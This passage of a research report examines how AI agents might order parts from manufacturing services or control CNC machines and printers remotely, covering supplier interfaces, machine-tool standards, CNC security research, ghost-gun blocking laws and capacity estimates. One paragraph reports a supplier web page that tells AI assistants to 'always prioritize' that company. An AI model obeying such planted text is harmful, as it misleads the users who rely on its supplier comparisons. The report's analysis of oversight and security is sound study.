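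Xometry's programming interface is built for suppliers. Their software can use it to fetch the files for accepted jobs, report progress and, with extra approval, see new job offers. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026) seems to misread Xometry's agent-friendly documentation as evidence that the buying side is opening up. Buyers can connect Xometry to their company's purchasing system, or get prices inside Fusion and two other CAD programs. An agent with access to one of those systems might be able to order through it, but the connection was built for human buyers.

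JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* comes closer to what an agent would need. It lets a customer's software get prices, place orders and track them through production and delivery. JLC3DP accepts uploaded design files for 3D-printed parts and prices them the same way. But JLCPCB reviews every company that applies and expects a certain monthly order volume, so the platform suits a business that resells parts better than someone who wants an agent to buy one bracket.

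A newer service called UFP is designed for agents from the start. Drio's *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*, a directory entry last updated in July 2026, lists the actions an agent can take:

- It can submit a design file and get offers from several suppliers, with prices and delivery dates.
- It can change the material or quantity, set a deadline, or limit the offers to suppliers in one country.
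- It can create an order, which produces a link to a payment page. The user enters an address and pays there, and UFP then places the order with the supplier.
- It can check on the order and answer questions from the supplier, after confirming each answer with the user.

An agent using UFP can do nearly everything except pay. The arrangement for answering questions implies that somebody in the shop may look at the file and find it unclear.

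The developer of Kiln, a program that lets agents run 3D printers, says agents can also use it to order from the 150 or more print shops in the Craftcloud network. Fractory, a metal fabrication service, is still building its agent interface and has a waiting list. 3D Printing Industry's *Meshy raises nearly $400M at $1.5B valuation in largest AI 3D round* reports that in April 2026 Meshy, which generates 3D models from text or pictures, connected its tools to a printing service run by the printer maker Formlabs. Meshy and Formlabs described this as the first end-to-end link between AI generation and professional manufacturing.

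Meshy claims that up to 97 per cent of its models succeed in slicing software, which would mean that a printer could make the shape. That is useful for a figurine, but a bracket that passes might still have holes in the wrong place.

All of these are published interfaces or claims about them. Stronger evidence would be a documented purchase in which an agent designed, ordered and received a part, and a test showed that the part worked. The record would also need to include what people did along the way. Public examples are hard to find, but most of these interfaces are only a few months old, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that agents can't make such purchases. An agent that can operate a web browser might also order through an ordinary website, and the account's owner might see no reason to publish the result.

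Even if an agent can place orders reliably, it would learn much more slowly from real parts than from simulations. AADvark's 20 rounds of revision on its scissors took about four hours. If each round had required a new set of parts with three-day delivery, the work would have taken two months, and every failed version would have cost money. An agent would do better to order parts only after running every check it can in software.

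AI agents that compare suppliers will also have to handle text that suppliers write to influence them. RapidDirect publishes a page instructing AI assistants to "always prioritize" the company when they answer questions about custom manufacturing. A person would recognise this as advertising, but a poorly designed agent might follow it and pay too much or choose a supplier unsuited to the part.

### Checks on customers and orders

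A manufacturing service has several reasons to identify its customers, including getting paid. An ordinary order gives the company an account, a payment record and a delivery address. A customer who wants to pay later must also pass a credit review. JLC3DP looks at the business of any company that wants to connect software to its service, but its stated concerns, the company's situation and order volume, are mainly commercial.

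These checks apply to the account holder. If an agent orders a part through a company's account, the company is still the customer and responsible for the order. UFP's payment page adds a safeguard, because a person has to see the order before payment. If a service let agents spend freely, the account holder might not find out about an order until the parcel arrived.

Xometry's order form lets buyers mark a part as subject to ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Under ITAR, sending the drawing of a controlled part to a foreign shop counts as an export, even if the finished part comes straight back to the United States. Xometry has suppliers in 50 countries, so it needs to know about the restriction before it chooses a shop. The buyer usually has to supply this information, because a part's legal status often depends on what it is designed for.

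American companies also have to avoid dealing with people and organisations under US sanctions, whatever they want to buy.

Engineers look at many orders before production, but the review that Xometry describes to its customers is for manufacturability. An experienced engineer might well recognise a weapon part and stop the order, but the purpose of most parts is much less obvious. The same flat plate with four holes could hold a motor in a washing machine or in a missile.

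This has led to disagreement about whether spreading production across many suppliers weakens oversight. The first argument that it does concerns confidentiality. Xometry identifies each job by an internal number that reveals neither the customer nor the project, and its suppliers sign non-disclosure agreements. UFP removes the buyer's contact details from messages to the supplier. Customers reasonably want to prevent suppliers from copying their products, but the machinist may have no idea what a part is for, whereas the owner of a traditional shop might have known the customer for years and visited the factory.

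A broker can see more than any one of its suppliers. Its records connect the customer's account with every file in the order and with previous orders, which is the same information a company with its own factories has. Dividing one order among ten shops therefore need not weaken oversight, provided that someone at the broker reviews the whole order and considers its purpose as well as whether the shops can make the parts.

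The concern is more serious when a project's parts come from unconnected companies, because then nobody outside the project sees the whole of it. Firms also build almost every complicated product this way, including cars and washing machines, so an investigator can infer very little from the practice alone. Companies could share warnings about suspicious customers, but they would have to reconcile that with the confidentiality they promise their other customers. Governments also control some things a machine shop can't make, such as explosives and nuclear material, and those controls apply however a project divides its metal parts among suppliers.

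## Remote control of machines over a network

When an AI system orders a part from an on-demand network, people in a machine shop decide whether and how to make it. Controlling a machine directly over a network would bypass those decisions. It would also leave the AI without the shop's help, unless someone on site still prepared the machine.

### Four levels of access

A modern CNC controller is a computer with a network port, and shops connect it to their local network much as an office connects its printers. Some older machines have only a serial port or load programs from a USB stick. A networked machine isn't necessarily reachable from the internet. Someone outside the building would usually have to go through the company's remote-access system, a cloud monitoring service or the machine maker's support connection.

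Connections also differ in what they allow:

| Level of access | What a remote party can do | Example with the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Reading status | See the running program, the part count and any alarms | Learn that the mill stopped after 12 brackets |
| Sending a program | Put new G-code on the controller or in its queue | Supply a version with the holes 55 mm apart |
| Changing offsets or parameters | Alter stored tool sizes, zero points and settings | Correct a bracket that came out 80.08 mm long |
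| Starting a cycle | Set the machine moving | Cut the next bracket |

A remote party can affect production without being able to start the machine. A new program does nothing until somebody selects it and presses the start button, but an operator who is expecting the file will probably do both. A changed offset can affect a batch that is already running.

### Standards for machine tools

Connecting machines to applications used to require separate software for almost every pairing of the two. Modern Machine Shop reports that Dave Edstrom, president of the MTConnect Institute, called this "adapter hell". The institute's standard, MTConnect, gives machines and applications a common vocabulary. An adapter translates the machine's own data into that vocabulary, and a program called an agent (not an AI agent) publishes it for other software to read. The MTConnect Institute's *Getting Started*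 lists machine monitoring, job scheduling and predictive maintenance among the standard's uses.

MTConnect lets software monitor a machine but not control it. PTC, an industrial software company, describes it as read-only, and NIST writes in an account of its own test bed that the standard focuses on what the agent sends to other software. A monitoring program can learn through MTConnect that a tool has broken, but it would need another connection to respond.

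OPC UA, a broader industrial standard, lets software write data as well as read it, according to PTC. Industry groups add specifications that define what the data means for each kind of equipment. The OPC Foundation's *Machine Tools* describes OPC 40501-1, the specification for machine tools, which the foundation developed with VDW, the German machine tool builders' association, and more than 90 companies. The specification covers monitoring and an overview of jobs. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 40501-1* (2024) defines terms including "program", "job" and "manual tool change".

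This information is intended mainly for people. umati, an initiative that promotes the standard, gives the examples of a shift supervisor who wants to hear about errors as soon as they occur and a machine operator who wants to see in the control room when a machine will next need attention. The standard can also provide forecasts, such as the time until the next tool change.

Another OPC UA specification, for job management, reaches the second level. VDW (2023) lists job management among the functions available for machinery in general, alongside counters and the transfer of results. According to the OPC Foundation, the specification defines a job order as the information a machine needs to carry out a task, which can include one or more programs.

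For the third and fourth levels, a remote party usually depends on what the machine's maker provides. The interface manual from isel, a German maker of CNC machines, lists functions such as Write_R_Var and Write_DestPos, whose names suggest they set a stored number and a destination position. EMCO, an Austrian maker, has an OPC UA server that translates each incoming request into either a query or a command for the machine's control. Machines loaded by robots also need to receive a start signal, but it often comes through a cable from the robot instead of over the shop's network.

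Two machines that support OPC UA may offer very different levels of access. Each machine's maker decides which values outside software can change, and the shop can restrict access further.

Figures for "connected" machines are easy to misread because they can include machines that only provide data. MachineMetrics' utilisation figures rely on this kind of connection, and because every machine in the company's sample is connected, the sample can't show what share of all machines is. NIST's list of available machine tools in its test bed also counts those that provide data. Neither source shows how many machines would accept a program from outside, and probably far fewer would also accept a start command.

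### Printer software and AI agents

People routinely start desktop 3D printers remotely. Programs such as OctoPrint let a user upload a file, start the print and watch it through a camera. A business with dozens of printers can manage them all from one screen.

Kiln, the program that can also order from print shops, gives AI agents this kind of control. It connects to OctoPrint and several other printer systems, and an agent can use it to search for a model, slice it, queue the print and monitor the result. The developer advertises 444 tools for agents, safety profiles for 28 printers, G-code checks and a watchdog for the heaters. The developer also claims that an agent can complete physical jobs "with zero human intervention", which might be true of the first print if someone has already loaded the plastic and cleared the plate. These are the developer's own claims and mostly concern small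 plastic printers, so they aren't evidence that an agent can run a metal powder-bed printer.

Some of the new agent tools for machine shops connect to the office software instead of the machines. StartProto's *MCP in Manufacturing* describes a connection that lets an agent read and change job orders and production schedules, but it doesn't mention controlling the machines. An agent could still affect what the machines make, because people work from the schedule. If it moved an order for 100 brackets to the top of the schedule, a machinist might set up the mill and make them. In the product's "plan mode", the agent lists the records it would change, and a user approves the list before the agent changes them.

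### What has to be at the machine

Whichever of the four levels of access a remote party has, a block of aluminium still has to be supplied and clamped in the vice. A remote party also can't replace a blunt cutter unless the machine already holds a spare. Most enclosed machines won't start a normal cycle with the door open, so somebody has to close it unless the door is automatic. On a printer, somebody usually has to clear the build plate between jobs, so an agent that queues 20 prints on five empty printers may get five parts and then have to wait.

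Automation lets a remote party work longer without help. In a cell like Aerotech Machining's, with 44 pallets, people could load enough work for a remote party to start many jobs. The remote party might also make a different part from one of the loaded blocks, if the block was large enough and the machine held the right cutters. On an ordinary mill with one vice, the remote party could cut only one side of one bracket before somebody had to step in.

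The remote party also needs to know whether the machine is ready. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) tested whether a language model that can read images could check this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a lathe program and a screenshot of the lathe's control panel. The model had to check three indicator lights, which show whether the collet (a sleeve that grips the bar) is closed and whether each of the two axes has found its reference position. It then compared the lights with the program. A command to start the spindle, for example, requires a closed collet.

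The model performed better overall when the researchers first showed it seven worked examples, but the test had only 16 cases, so one more correct answer raises a score by about six percentage points. The method could be useful on a machine with no data connection, because a camera pointed at the screen would provide some of the first level of access. However, the collet light can't show whether the collet holds the right bar, or any bar at all. On a connected machine, software could read the three signals directly, with less risk of error than interpreting a picture.

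### Security studies

In 2022, the cybersecurity company Trend Micro published the best-known security study of CNC controllers. It examined controllers from four makers, including Haas, Okuma and Heidenhain, and demonstrated several types of attack. Industrial Cyber's *Trend Micro identifies security risks faced by CNC machines* quotes the researchers as saying they "rarely found" common protections such as access control. This affects all four levels, because a controller that doesn't check who is connecting can't limit a visitor to reading data.

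The consequences of such attacks fall into a few types:

- **Stoppage.** The machine stops or locks out its operator, and the shop loses production time.
- **Damage.** A wrong movement breaks the tool, the part or the machine.
- **Altered parts.** The machine appears to work normally but makes parts with small defects. Trend Micro's *Uncovering Security Weak Spots in Industry 4.0 CNC Machines* calls them "microdefects".
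- **Theft.** An intruder copies programs or production data, which can reveal a customer's design.

Altered parts may be the hardest to notice. Shops rarely measure every dimension of every part, so inspection can miss an error such as a wrong hole spacing. In 2016, a group including researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel altered the design file for a small drone's 3D-printed propeller. The propeller broke in flight and the drone crashed.

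The makers have since fixed some of the problems Trend Micro found. Trend Micro's *The Security Risks Faced by CNC Machines in Industry 4.0 Part 3* (2022) says that it contacted the four makers between November 2021 and March 2022, that all of them replied, and that most had addressed the findings "to varying degrees". But Trend Micro's *Uncovering Security Blind Spots in CNC Machines* says that all four had taken steps, ranging from better documentation to patches and new security features. The US government's industrial security team published advisories on the Haas and Heidenhain controllers.

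A patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, and shops often keep machine tools for decades, so some remedies change the network around the machine. Kovacs, reporting on the study for SecurityWeek, says Trend Micro recommends intrusion detection, dividing the network into segments, correct configuration and regular updates. If the office computers and the mill are on different segments, someone who breaks into an office computer can't automatically reach the mill.

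Trend Micro sells security products, so it has an interest in emphasizing the risk, although the official advisories support at least some of its findings. The study shows what an intruder could do to the controllers it tested, but not how often this happens or how many machines worldwide are exposed.

### Relocation locks, export controls and authorisation

Some manufacturers and governments restrict who can use a machine tool. Their restrictions mostly concern where the machine is, so they do less to limit who controls it over a network.

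Several large machine tool makers, including DMG Mori, fit relocation locks to some of their machines. If the lock detects that the machine has been moved, it disables the machine until the maker or a dealer unlocks it. This is meant to stop buyers from passing machines on to people who couldn't legally have bought them. Owners can reasonably object to needing a company's permission to move or resell their own equipment, but a dealer can unlock the machine after checking the new site, so an honest owner faces a delay and perhaps a fee. A relocation lock doesn't stop someone from controlling the machine remotely where it stands.

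Export controls have a similar aim. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries have agreed to control exports of certain precise machine tools because weapons makers can use them. The rules depend on how many axes can move together and how closely the machine can return to the same position. For a five-axis mill with less than a metre of travel, the threshold is 0.9 micrometres, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. The rules do not cover many ordinary mills. In 2024 the United States also introduced controls on some metal printers with advanced monitoring.

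Critics of export controls argue that buyers can get machines through other countries or from suppliers outside the agreement. Supporters reply that this takes time and money, and that a smuggled machine is hard to service. A remote user, however, doesn't need to import a machine. Any rules on sending technical data abroad still apply, but a customs officer has no chance to inspect a program sent over a network to a machine already in a lawful factory.

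A manufacturer can instead restrict remote commands. Bambu Lab, a Chinese maker of desktop printers, announced in January 2025 that new firmware would require authorisation for certain operations, including starting a print over a network. The company said it wanted to protect printers from unauthorised access. Many users objected that the change would also block software from other developers and give Bambu Lab too much control over printers they owned. Bambu Lab responded by offering a "developer mode" that leaves the local connection open, at the owner's risk. Kiln still advertises control of Bambu Lab printers, both locally and through the company's cloud service.

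Authorisation applies directly to remote control, but it checks whether the sender has permission, not what the part is for. An AI agent with its owner's account details would pass the same check as the owner.

### Laws that would make machines refuse firearm parts

In 2026, New York and California responded to the spread of "ghost guns", privately made firearms without serial numbers, by passing laws that could eventually require printers to check the part itself. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes and submitted to US federal authorities rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many of these guns were made with printers.

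New York's governor signed the state's 3D printer law on 27 May, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). The law requires "blocking technology" that evaluates each file and refuses to print firearms or certain firearm parts. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a three-dimensional printer to also include any machine that makes three-dimensional changes to an object from a digital file by subtractive manufacturing, which, read literally, covers a CNC mill.

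The requirement is years away and may never take effect. A working group must convene within 90 days of the section taking effect and make recommendations within a year. A state agency then has nine months to write the rules, and the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) starts the sales ban a year after that. If every stage takes the maximum time, the process takes about three years. If the working group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the agency doesn't have to write rules until the group changes its mind.

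The sales ban exempts only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. These buyers need written approval from the attorney general before taking delivery of a machine without blocking technology.

California's governor approved a weaker law, AB 2047, on 26 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), depends on the standards body ASTM:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
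2. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations.
3. One year later, it becomes illegal to sell a printer in California that doesn't meet the department's requirements.
4. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and used all 24 months, the sales ban would start in July 2030. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), an earlier version of the bill set a fixed date of 1 December 2029, required a public list of approved printers, and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make firearms.

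Supporters and critics disagree about which printers the law covers. Moms Demand Action, which campaigned for the law, says in *Leading the Way* that it focuses on consumer printers. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reported in August that legislators had removed an exemption for industrial printers. The final text doesn't restore that exemption. It does exempt printers used exclusively for making entertainment props, and it lets the department add other exceptions, which might eventually include industrial machines.

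Other states have restricted what people do with printers. In Washington, a bill to require blocking technology died on 12 March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). The governor signed a separate bill on 24 March, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026). Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* explains that this second bill concerns intent and has little effect on ordinary printing. On 4 May, Colorado's governor signed a law against printing firearms and their components, according to Colorado House Democrats' *CO Dems' Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns* (2026).

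The main technical objection to blocking is that a part's shape doesn't reveal its purpose. 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills* reports an electronics company's argument that pipes, brackets and wheelchair parts can resemble gun parts. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops geometric search software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this problem. Both may be partly right, because software can probably recognise a close copy of a known design but not judge an unfamiliar one.

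Even accurate software could also block mostly harmless jobs, because nearly all print jobs are harmless. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose one job in 10,000 is a firearm part, and the software catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 95 firearm parts and 9,999 harmless ones. For half of the blocked jobs to be firearm parts, the software could wrongly block only about one harmless job in 10,500. The standard for false alarms would therefore matter as much as the standard for detection.

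Another difficulty with CNC machines is that the software would have to work out the finished shape from the program, the cutters and the starting block, as MillBill's simulator does. But a controller may not have the block's size, and each program may cover only one of several setups.

Critics also doubt that blocking would stop determined people. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that such people could build their own printers from widely available equipment. Bill Decker told Lieb that "it's not going to work", although his Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation. Barros Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* describes the counterargument that the inconvenience would discourage most would-be makers. That seems plausible for casual users, but the effect on gun crime may be small while people can get guns in other ways. Officials cited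 in the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) say that guns built from kits are far more common than guns made from scratch on printers.

Privacy is another concern, since every job would pass through the check. If the software sent files to an outside server, a company might have to reveal unreleased designs, and a workshop without an internet connection couldn't print. Neither state's definition of blocking technology requires an outside server, so a check inside the printer could avoid both problems if the printer could store and update what it needed to recognise firearm parts.

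If the technology worked, a printer would refuse to make a firearm part whether the file came from its owner, an intruder or an AI agent. However, the two laws regulate sales, so they wouldn't add the check to a machine that stayed with its current owner. The check would also screen only for firearms and related parts.

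## How much capacity exists and where it is

The machine tools in workshops far outnumber those sold in a year. Trade associations track what companies spend on new machines, but recent counts of machines in use are hard to find, so any figure for the world's stock is an estimate.

### What companies spend on machine tools

The German builders' association, VDW, collects figures from more than 50 countries. Its first estimates for 2025 appeared in March in VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2026), and revised ones followed in June in VDW's *Market Report 2025* (2026):

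| Purchases in 2025 | March estimate | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| China | €25.2bn (32%) | €23.4bn (31%) |
| United States | €11.1bn (14%) | €10.2bn (14%) |
| Germany | 5.7% | €4.6bn (6%) |
| India | 5.4% | €4.0bn (5%) |
| World | about €79bn | €76.1bn |

The world total for March is China's €25.2 billion divided by its 32 per cent share. A revision three months later lowered China's figure by 7 per cent and the American figure by 8 per cent, and changed the Chinese market's growth from a 5 per cent rise to a 3 per cent fall.

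VDW calculates a country's purchases as production minus exports plus imports, so an error in any of the three also affects the purchases figure. The trade figures also include used machines.

Only some of this money is spent on flexible CNC machines. About €51.7 billion goes to machines that cut metal, such as mills, lathes, grinders and lasers, but the customs categories behind that figure also cover manual machines and production lines built to make a single part. Another €24.0 billion goes to machines that form metal. A press brake, which bends sheet metal, can make many products with a few standard tools, but a stamping press needs a new die for each shape.

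The total can depend heavily on which machines are counted. IBISWorld's *Private investment in metalworking machinery* (2025) puts American spending at $32 billion for 2025, while VDW puts the American market at $11.6 billion. IBISWorld's figure apparently covers a wider range of machinery, although its short definition would fit an ordinary mill or lathe.

### How many CNC machines there are

The closest thing to a count is a model by Fraunhofer (2012), a German research organisation, which checked the result with industry representatives. Fraunhofer estimated that 3.5 million metalworking machine tools were in operation in the European Union's 27 member states. About a fifth of them, 750,000, were CNC machines.

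For the whole world, a rough estimate is possible from yearly purchases and service life. If companies spend F euros a year on cutting machines, a share s of that money goes on CNC machines, the average machine costs p euros and each one lasts L years, the number in use is:

N = F s L / p

World machine tool output averaged about €74 billion a year from 2011 to 2025, according to VDW. If cutting machines made up 68 per cent of that, as they did in 2025, their annual output (F) was about €50 billion. There is no good figure for the CNC share of that value (s), but it should be high because manual machines are cheap, so 85 per cent is a reasonable guess.

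The average price of a machine is less certain. The Japanese builders' association, JMTBA, counted 41,855 numerically controlled machines worth ¥1.1 trillion in its survey of 72 member companies, *2025年数値制御（NC）工作機械 生産実績等調査* (2026). That is about ¥26 million (€156,000) each. Many Chinese machines cost less, and so did older ones. Japanese machine tools averaged only ¥13 million in 2008, according to JMTBA (2025).

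Service life varies too. According to CECIMO's *Factsheet on Sustainable Manufacturing* (2022), from the European builders' association, owners often refurbish machine tools that are between 5 and 15 years old, so many must last well beyond ten years. These assumptions give a wide range:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service life | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Average price | €160,000 | €120,000 | €80,000 |
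| CNC machines in use | 2.7 million | 5.3 million | 10.6 million |

Using a single year's sales instead of a long average would make the estimate much worse. Japanese builders made 95,310 machine tools in 2008, 28,281 in 2009 and 67,607 in 2010. Multiplying by a 15-year service life gives a stock of 1.4 million Japanese-built machines from the 2008 figure and 420,000 from the 2009 figure.

Fraunhofer's model, which puts the EU stock at 750,000 machines, suggests a world total towards the low end. Europe accounts for about 26 per cent of world purchases, and if it also had 26 per cent of the machines, there would be about 2.9 million worldwide. But the model is 14 years old, and CNC machines have probably replaced many manual ones since then. A world total of between three and six million seems most likely, though it could be higher.

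### Where the machines are

China probably has more CNC machines than any other country. Its 31 per cent share of recent purchases by value may understate its share of the machines, because they cost less there. It could also overstate that share, because countries that industrialised earlier have more old machines still running. If these errors roughly cancel out, a world stock of five million would include about 1.5 million machines in China, 700,000 in the United States and 300,000 in Germany.

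China makes 36 per cent of the world's machine tools by value, and in 2025 it overtook Germany as the largest exporter. Its machine tool imports fell from €10.6 billion in 2012 to €4.7 billion in 2025. This drop slightly overstates China's independence from foreign manufacturers, because German and Japanese companies increasingly build machines in China for Chinese customers instead of exporting to them.

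The United States depends much more on foreign builders. Its imports were worth more than half of its purchases in 2025. India is still a small market by comparison, but its purchases have tripled in rupee terms over ten years.

Russia shows how supply can shift when countries restrict exports. VDW estimates from other countries' trade figures that 93 per cent of Russia's machine tool imports now come from China. Even so, Russia's total machine tool imports fell by a fifth in 2025.

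### Who owns them

The machines are spread over many sites. The CAM software company CloudNC estimates that there are about 100,000 CNC machining facilities in China, 86,000 in Europe, 35,500 in the United States, 30,000 in Japan and 20,000 in India. The American figure comes from Census data, but the Chinese one relies partly on CloudNC's own modelling of very small workshops. CloudNC sells to these businesses, so it has a reason to present the market as large.

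Dividing Fraunhofer's figure of 750,000 machines by the 86,000 European facilities gives an average of about nine machines per facility. The two figures are from different years and cover slightly different areas, but the average fits the usual picture of an industry made up mostly of small shops. To use 10,000 machines, an AI system might have to deal with more than a thousand owners.

Some very large factories are far above the average of nine. Many machines belong to captive factories, which make parts only for their owner's products. Carmakers and their suppliers bought almost half of German machine tool production until the mid-2010s, but only 23 per cent in 2025. Makers of other machinery are now the largest customer group, at 27 per cent, and aerospace has passed 10 per cent.

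An outsider can't simply place an order with a captive factory. A car plant may also have set up its CNC machines in a line to make one engine part, with fixtures that fit nothing else. Electric cars need fewer machined parts, so some of those lines may become idle. Their owners could sell the machines or switch the lines to other work, which would require new fixtures and programs, and sometimes different machines.

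### Industrial and desktop 3D printers

The best-known survey of the 3D printing industry is the annual Wohlers Report. ASTM International (2026), its publisher, gives total revenue of $24.2 billion in 2025, up 10.9 per cent on the previous year. 3D Printing Industry (2026) breaks it down in dollars:

| Segment | Revenue in 2025 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing services | $11.7bn | 48% | 15.5% |
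| Printer sales and servicing | $6.2bn | 26% | 3.6% |
| Materials | $4.9bn | 20% | |
| Software | $1.4bn | 6% | |

Services grew much faster than printer sales, which suggests companies are using their existing printers more heavily. It also means a lot of printing capacity is for hire, whereas many machine tools are used only by their owners.

The $6.2 billion spent on 3D printers, including servicing and desktop models, is about a tenth of what companies spend on metal-cutting machines.

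Estimates of the industry's size differ widely. Masuch (2026), in *Uneven Growth in a Maturing Industry*, reports that Ampower, a Hamburg consultancy, puts the market at €11 billion, about half of Wohlers' estimate of roughly €21 billion. The two firms probably count different services and companies. VDW's statistics include only €344 million of 3D printers, but Ampower reports more than €1 billion in sales of metal powder-bed printers alone, so VDW must be missing most of the market.

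Counting all 3D printers together would give a misleading picture of industrial capacity, because €1 billion in sales could mean 2 million desktop printers at €500 each or 2,000 metal printers at €500,000 each. If metal powder-bed sales were €1 billion a year, ten years of sales would total about 20,000 machines at that illustrative €500,000 price, or 100,000 at €100,000. Both totals are far below the millions of CNC machines.

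Ampower found that sales of desktop plastic printers, which cost less than €10,000, grew by more than 30 per cent, against 6 to 8 per cent for industrial systems. Revenue from these desktop printers now nearly equals that from all industrial printers, metal and plastic combined. Businesses now use many of them to make prototypes, fixtures and some finished parts.

Shipment data from the market research firm CONTEXT, which 3D Printing Industry reports as percentages only, show the same split:

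- Shipments of entry-level printers, which cost less than $2,500, surged in both the first and third quarters of 2025.
- Midrange shipments were 16 per cent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter and 13 per cent lower in the third.
- Industrial shipments fell by 14 per cent in the first quarter and returned to modest growth by the third, almost entirely because of Chinese suppliers and metal printers.

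Regional figures measure the industry's growth and exports, not the location of its printers. Companies in Asia and the Pacific reported average revenue growth of 19.8 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent in the Americas and 9.0 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. China exported about $1.84 billion of printers and components in 2025, roughly three times as much as the next-largest exporter.

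### Why idle machines are not spare capacity

Most of the world's machine tools cut for only a quarter to a third of the day. Some could produce several times as much as they do, but an idle machine is useful only if a machinist, the right material and suitable tooling are available at the same time.

Suppose a shop has M machines, W machinists on the shift, and each machinist can look after k machines. The largest number it can run at once is:

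min(M, kW)

A shop with ten mills and three machinists, each of whom can run two mills, can run only six mills at once. When those six are busy, a new order has to wait or displace another job even though four mills are idle, and buying an eleventh mill would not change that.

Nights and weekends are the largest block of idle time, but using them also requires more staff. A week has 168 hours and a machinist works about 40 of them, so keeping someone at a machine around the clock takes more than four people. Lights-out (unattended) operation reduces that number, mainly for familiar parts.

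How much the other shortages matter depends on how soon somebody needs the parts. Aluminium bar and standard cutters usually arrive within days, a special fixture may take a few weeks, and training a machinist takes years. On a rush job, any missing item can leave a machine idle, but over several months, a shortage of machinists is the most likely limit on output.

CloudNC estimates a shortage of about 45,000 machinists in the United States. It assumes that machines run at 60 per cent of capacity when they could run at 75 per cent, and that a lack of labour and programming accounts for half of the gap. Closing that half would raise output by 7.5 / 60, or 12.5 per cent. CloudNC values the extra output at about $190 billion and divides it by $4.2 million of output per machinist.

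CloudNC starts from total output of $1.5 trillion, which, at $4.2 million per machinist, implies about 357,000 machinists. The dollar figures cancel out, leaving a shortage equal to 12.5 per cent of that workforce. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that labour explains half the gap, so it can't show whether labour or machines are scarcer. Within CloudNC's own range of 30 to 70 per cent for labour's share, the shortage could be anywhere from 27,000 to 63,000 machinists. CloudNC sells software that programs CNC machines, so it benefits if shops believe that labour is holding them back.

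A lack of machines is probably not the main thing stopping shops from making more parts, since demand for new machines has been weak. American purchases fell by 9 per cent in 2025, and German builders ran at 75.6 per cent of their capacity, well below their long-term average. Builders with idle plants can also increase production quickly, as in 2010, when Japanese output more than doubled in a year.

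This evidence has a weakness, because low demand for parts would leave machines, machinists and builders idle at once. Tariffs may also have deterred some American buyers. Machinists are probably scarcer than machines, but confirming this would require vacancy and wage figures, ideally from a year when shops had plenty of orders.

### The suppliers behind the builders

Most machine tool builders buy some of their most important components from specialists. A typical CNC mill needs:

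- a controller
- motors and drives, which move the axes
- ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight movement
- linear guides, which keep that movement straight
- encoders, which measure the position of each axis
- spindle bearings, which hold the cutter steady at high speed.

Fanuc, Siemens, Mitsubishi Electric and Heidenhain sell controllers to many competing machine tool builders, although some builders, including Haas and Okuma, make their own. Heidenhain also makes encoders. VDW's membership list includes several other component makers, such as Bosch Rexroth, SKF and Schneeberger. The list doesn't give market shares, so it can't show how hard any of these companies would be to replace.

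According to Ampower, 107 companies made powder-bed metal 3D printers in 2025, up from 96 the year before, but ten of them took 78 per cent of the revenue. Many printer makers buy from specialist suppliers both their lasers and the moving mirrors that steer the beam.

A disruption at one of these suppliers would slow the production of new machines long before it affected most of the existing ones. A mill's cast-iron frame can outlast several controllers, so owners refurbishing an old machine often keep the frame and replace the controller, drives and spindle. Without replacement components, shops could keep most of their machines running for years by repairing electronics and taking parts from other machines, but the number in working order would gradually fall.

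## What these machines can make and in what quantity

A mill may need several replacement controllers over its life, and mills can't make them. Machine shops also can't make the chips, magnets and batteries in many of the products that use their parts. Calling these machines "general-purpose" is fair if it means that one machine can make many different parts, but misleading if it means that a building full of them could make any product.

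### The range of parts

CNC machines and industrial printers are good at making brackets, housings, shafts, gears, moulds and fixtures. These are solid pieces, usually of a single material, and they work mainly because they are the right shape. Size is rarely a problem. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating factories, cites a study for General Motors that found that 90 per cent of car parts weigh 2 kg or less.

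A few machines can make many different parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a group of six computer-controlled mills and drills at Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts, with up to 16 kinds in progress at once. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each shift. But the group mainly made hoists and winches, so many of the 500 parts were probably similar.

Other products depend on chemistry, on the structure of the material or on extreme precision, and they need their own factories:

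| Product | What its factory does | What a machine shop can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Builds up circuits on silicon in hundreds of steps, in a clean room | Heat sinks and enclosures |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Coats thin foils, stacks or rolls them, and adds electrolyte | The case |
| Strong magnets | Presses rare-earth powder in a magnetic field and heats it until it fuses | Grinding to the final size |
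| Ball bearings | Grinds and polishes hardened steel until it is round to a fraction of a micrometre | The housing around the bearing |
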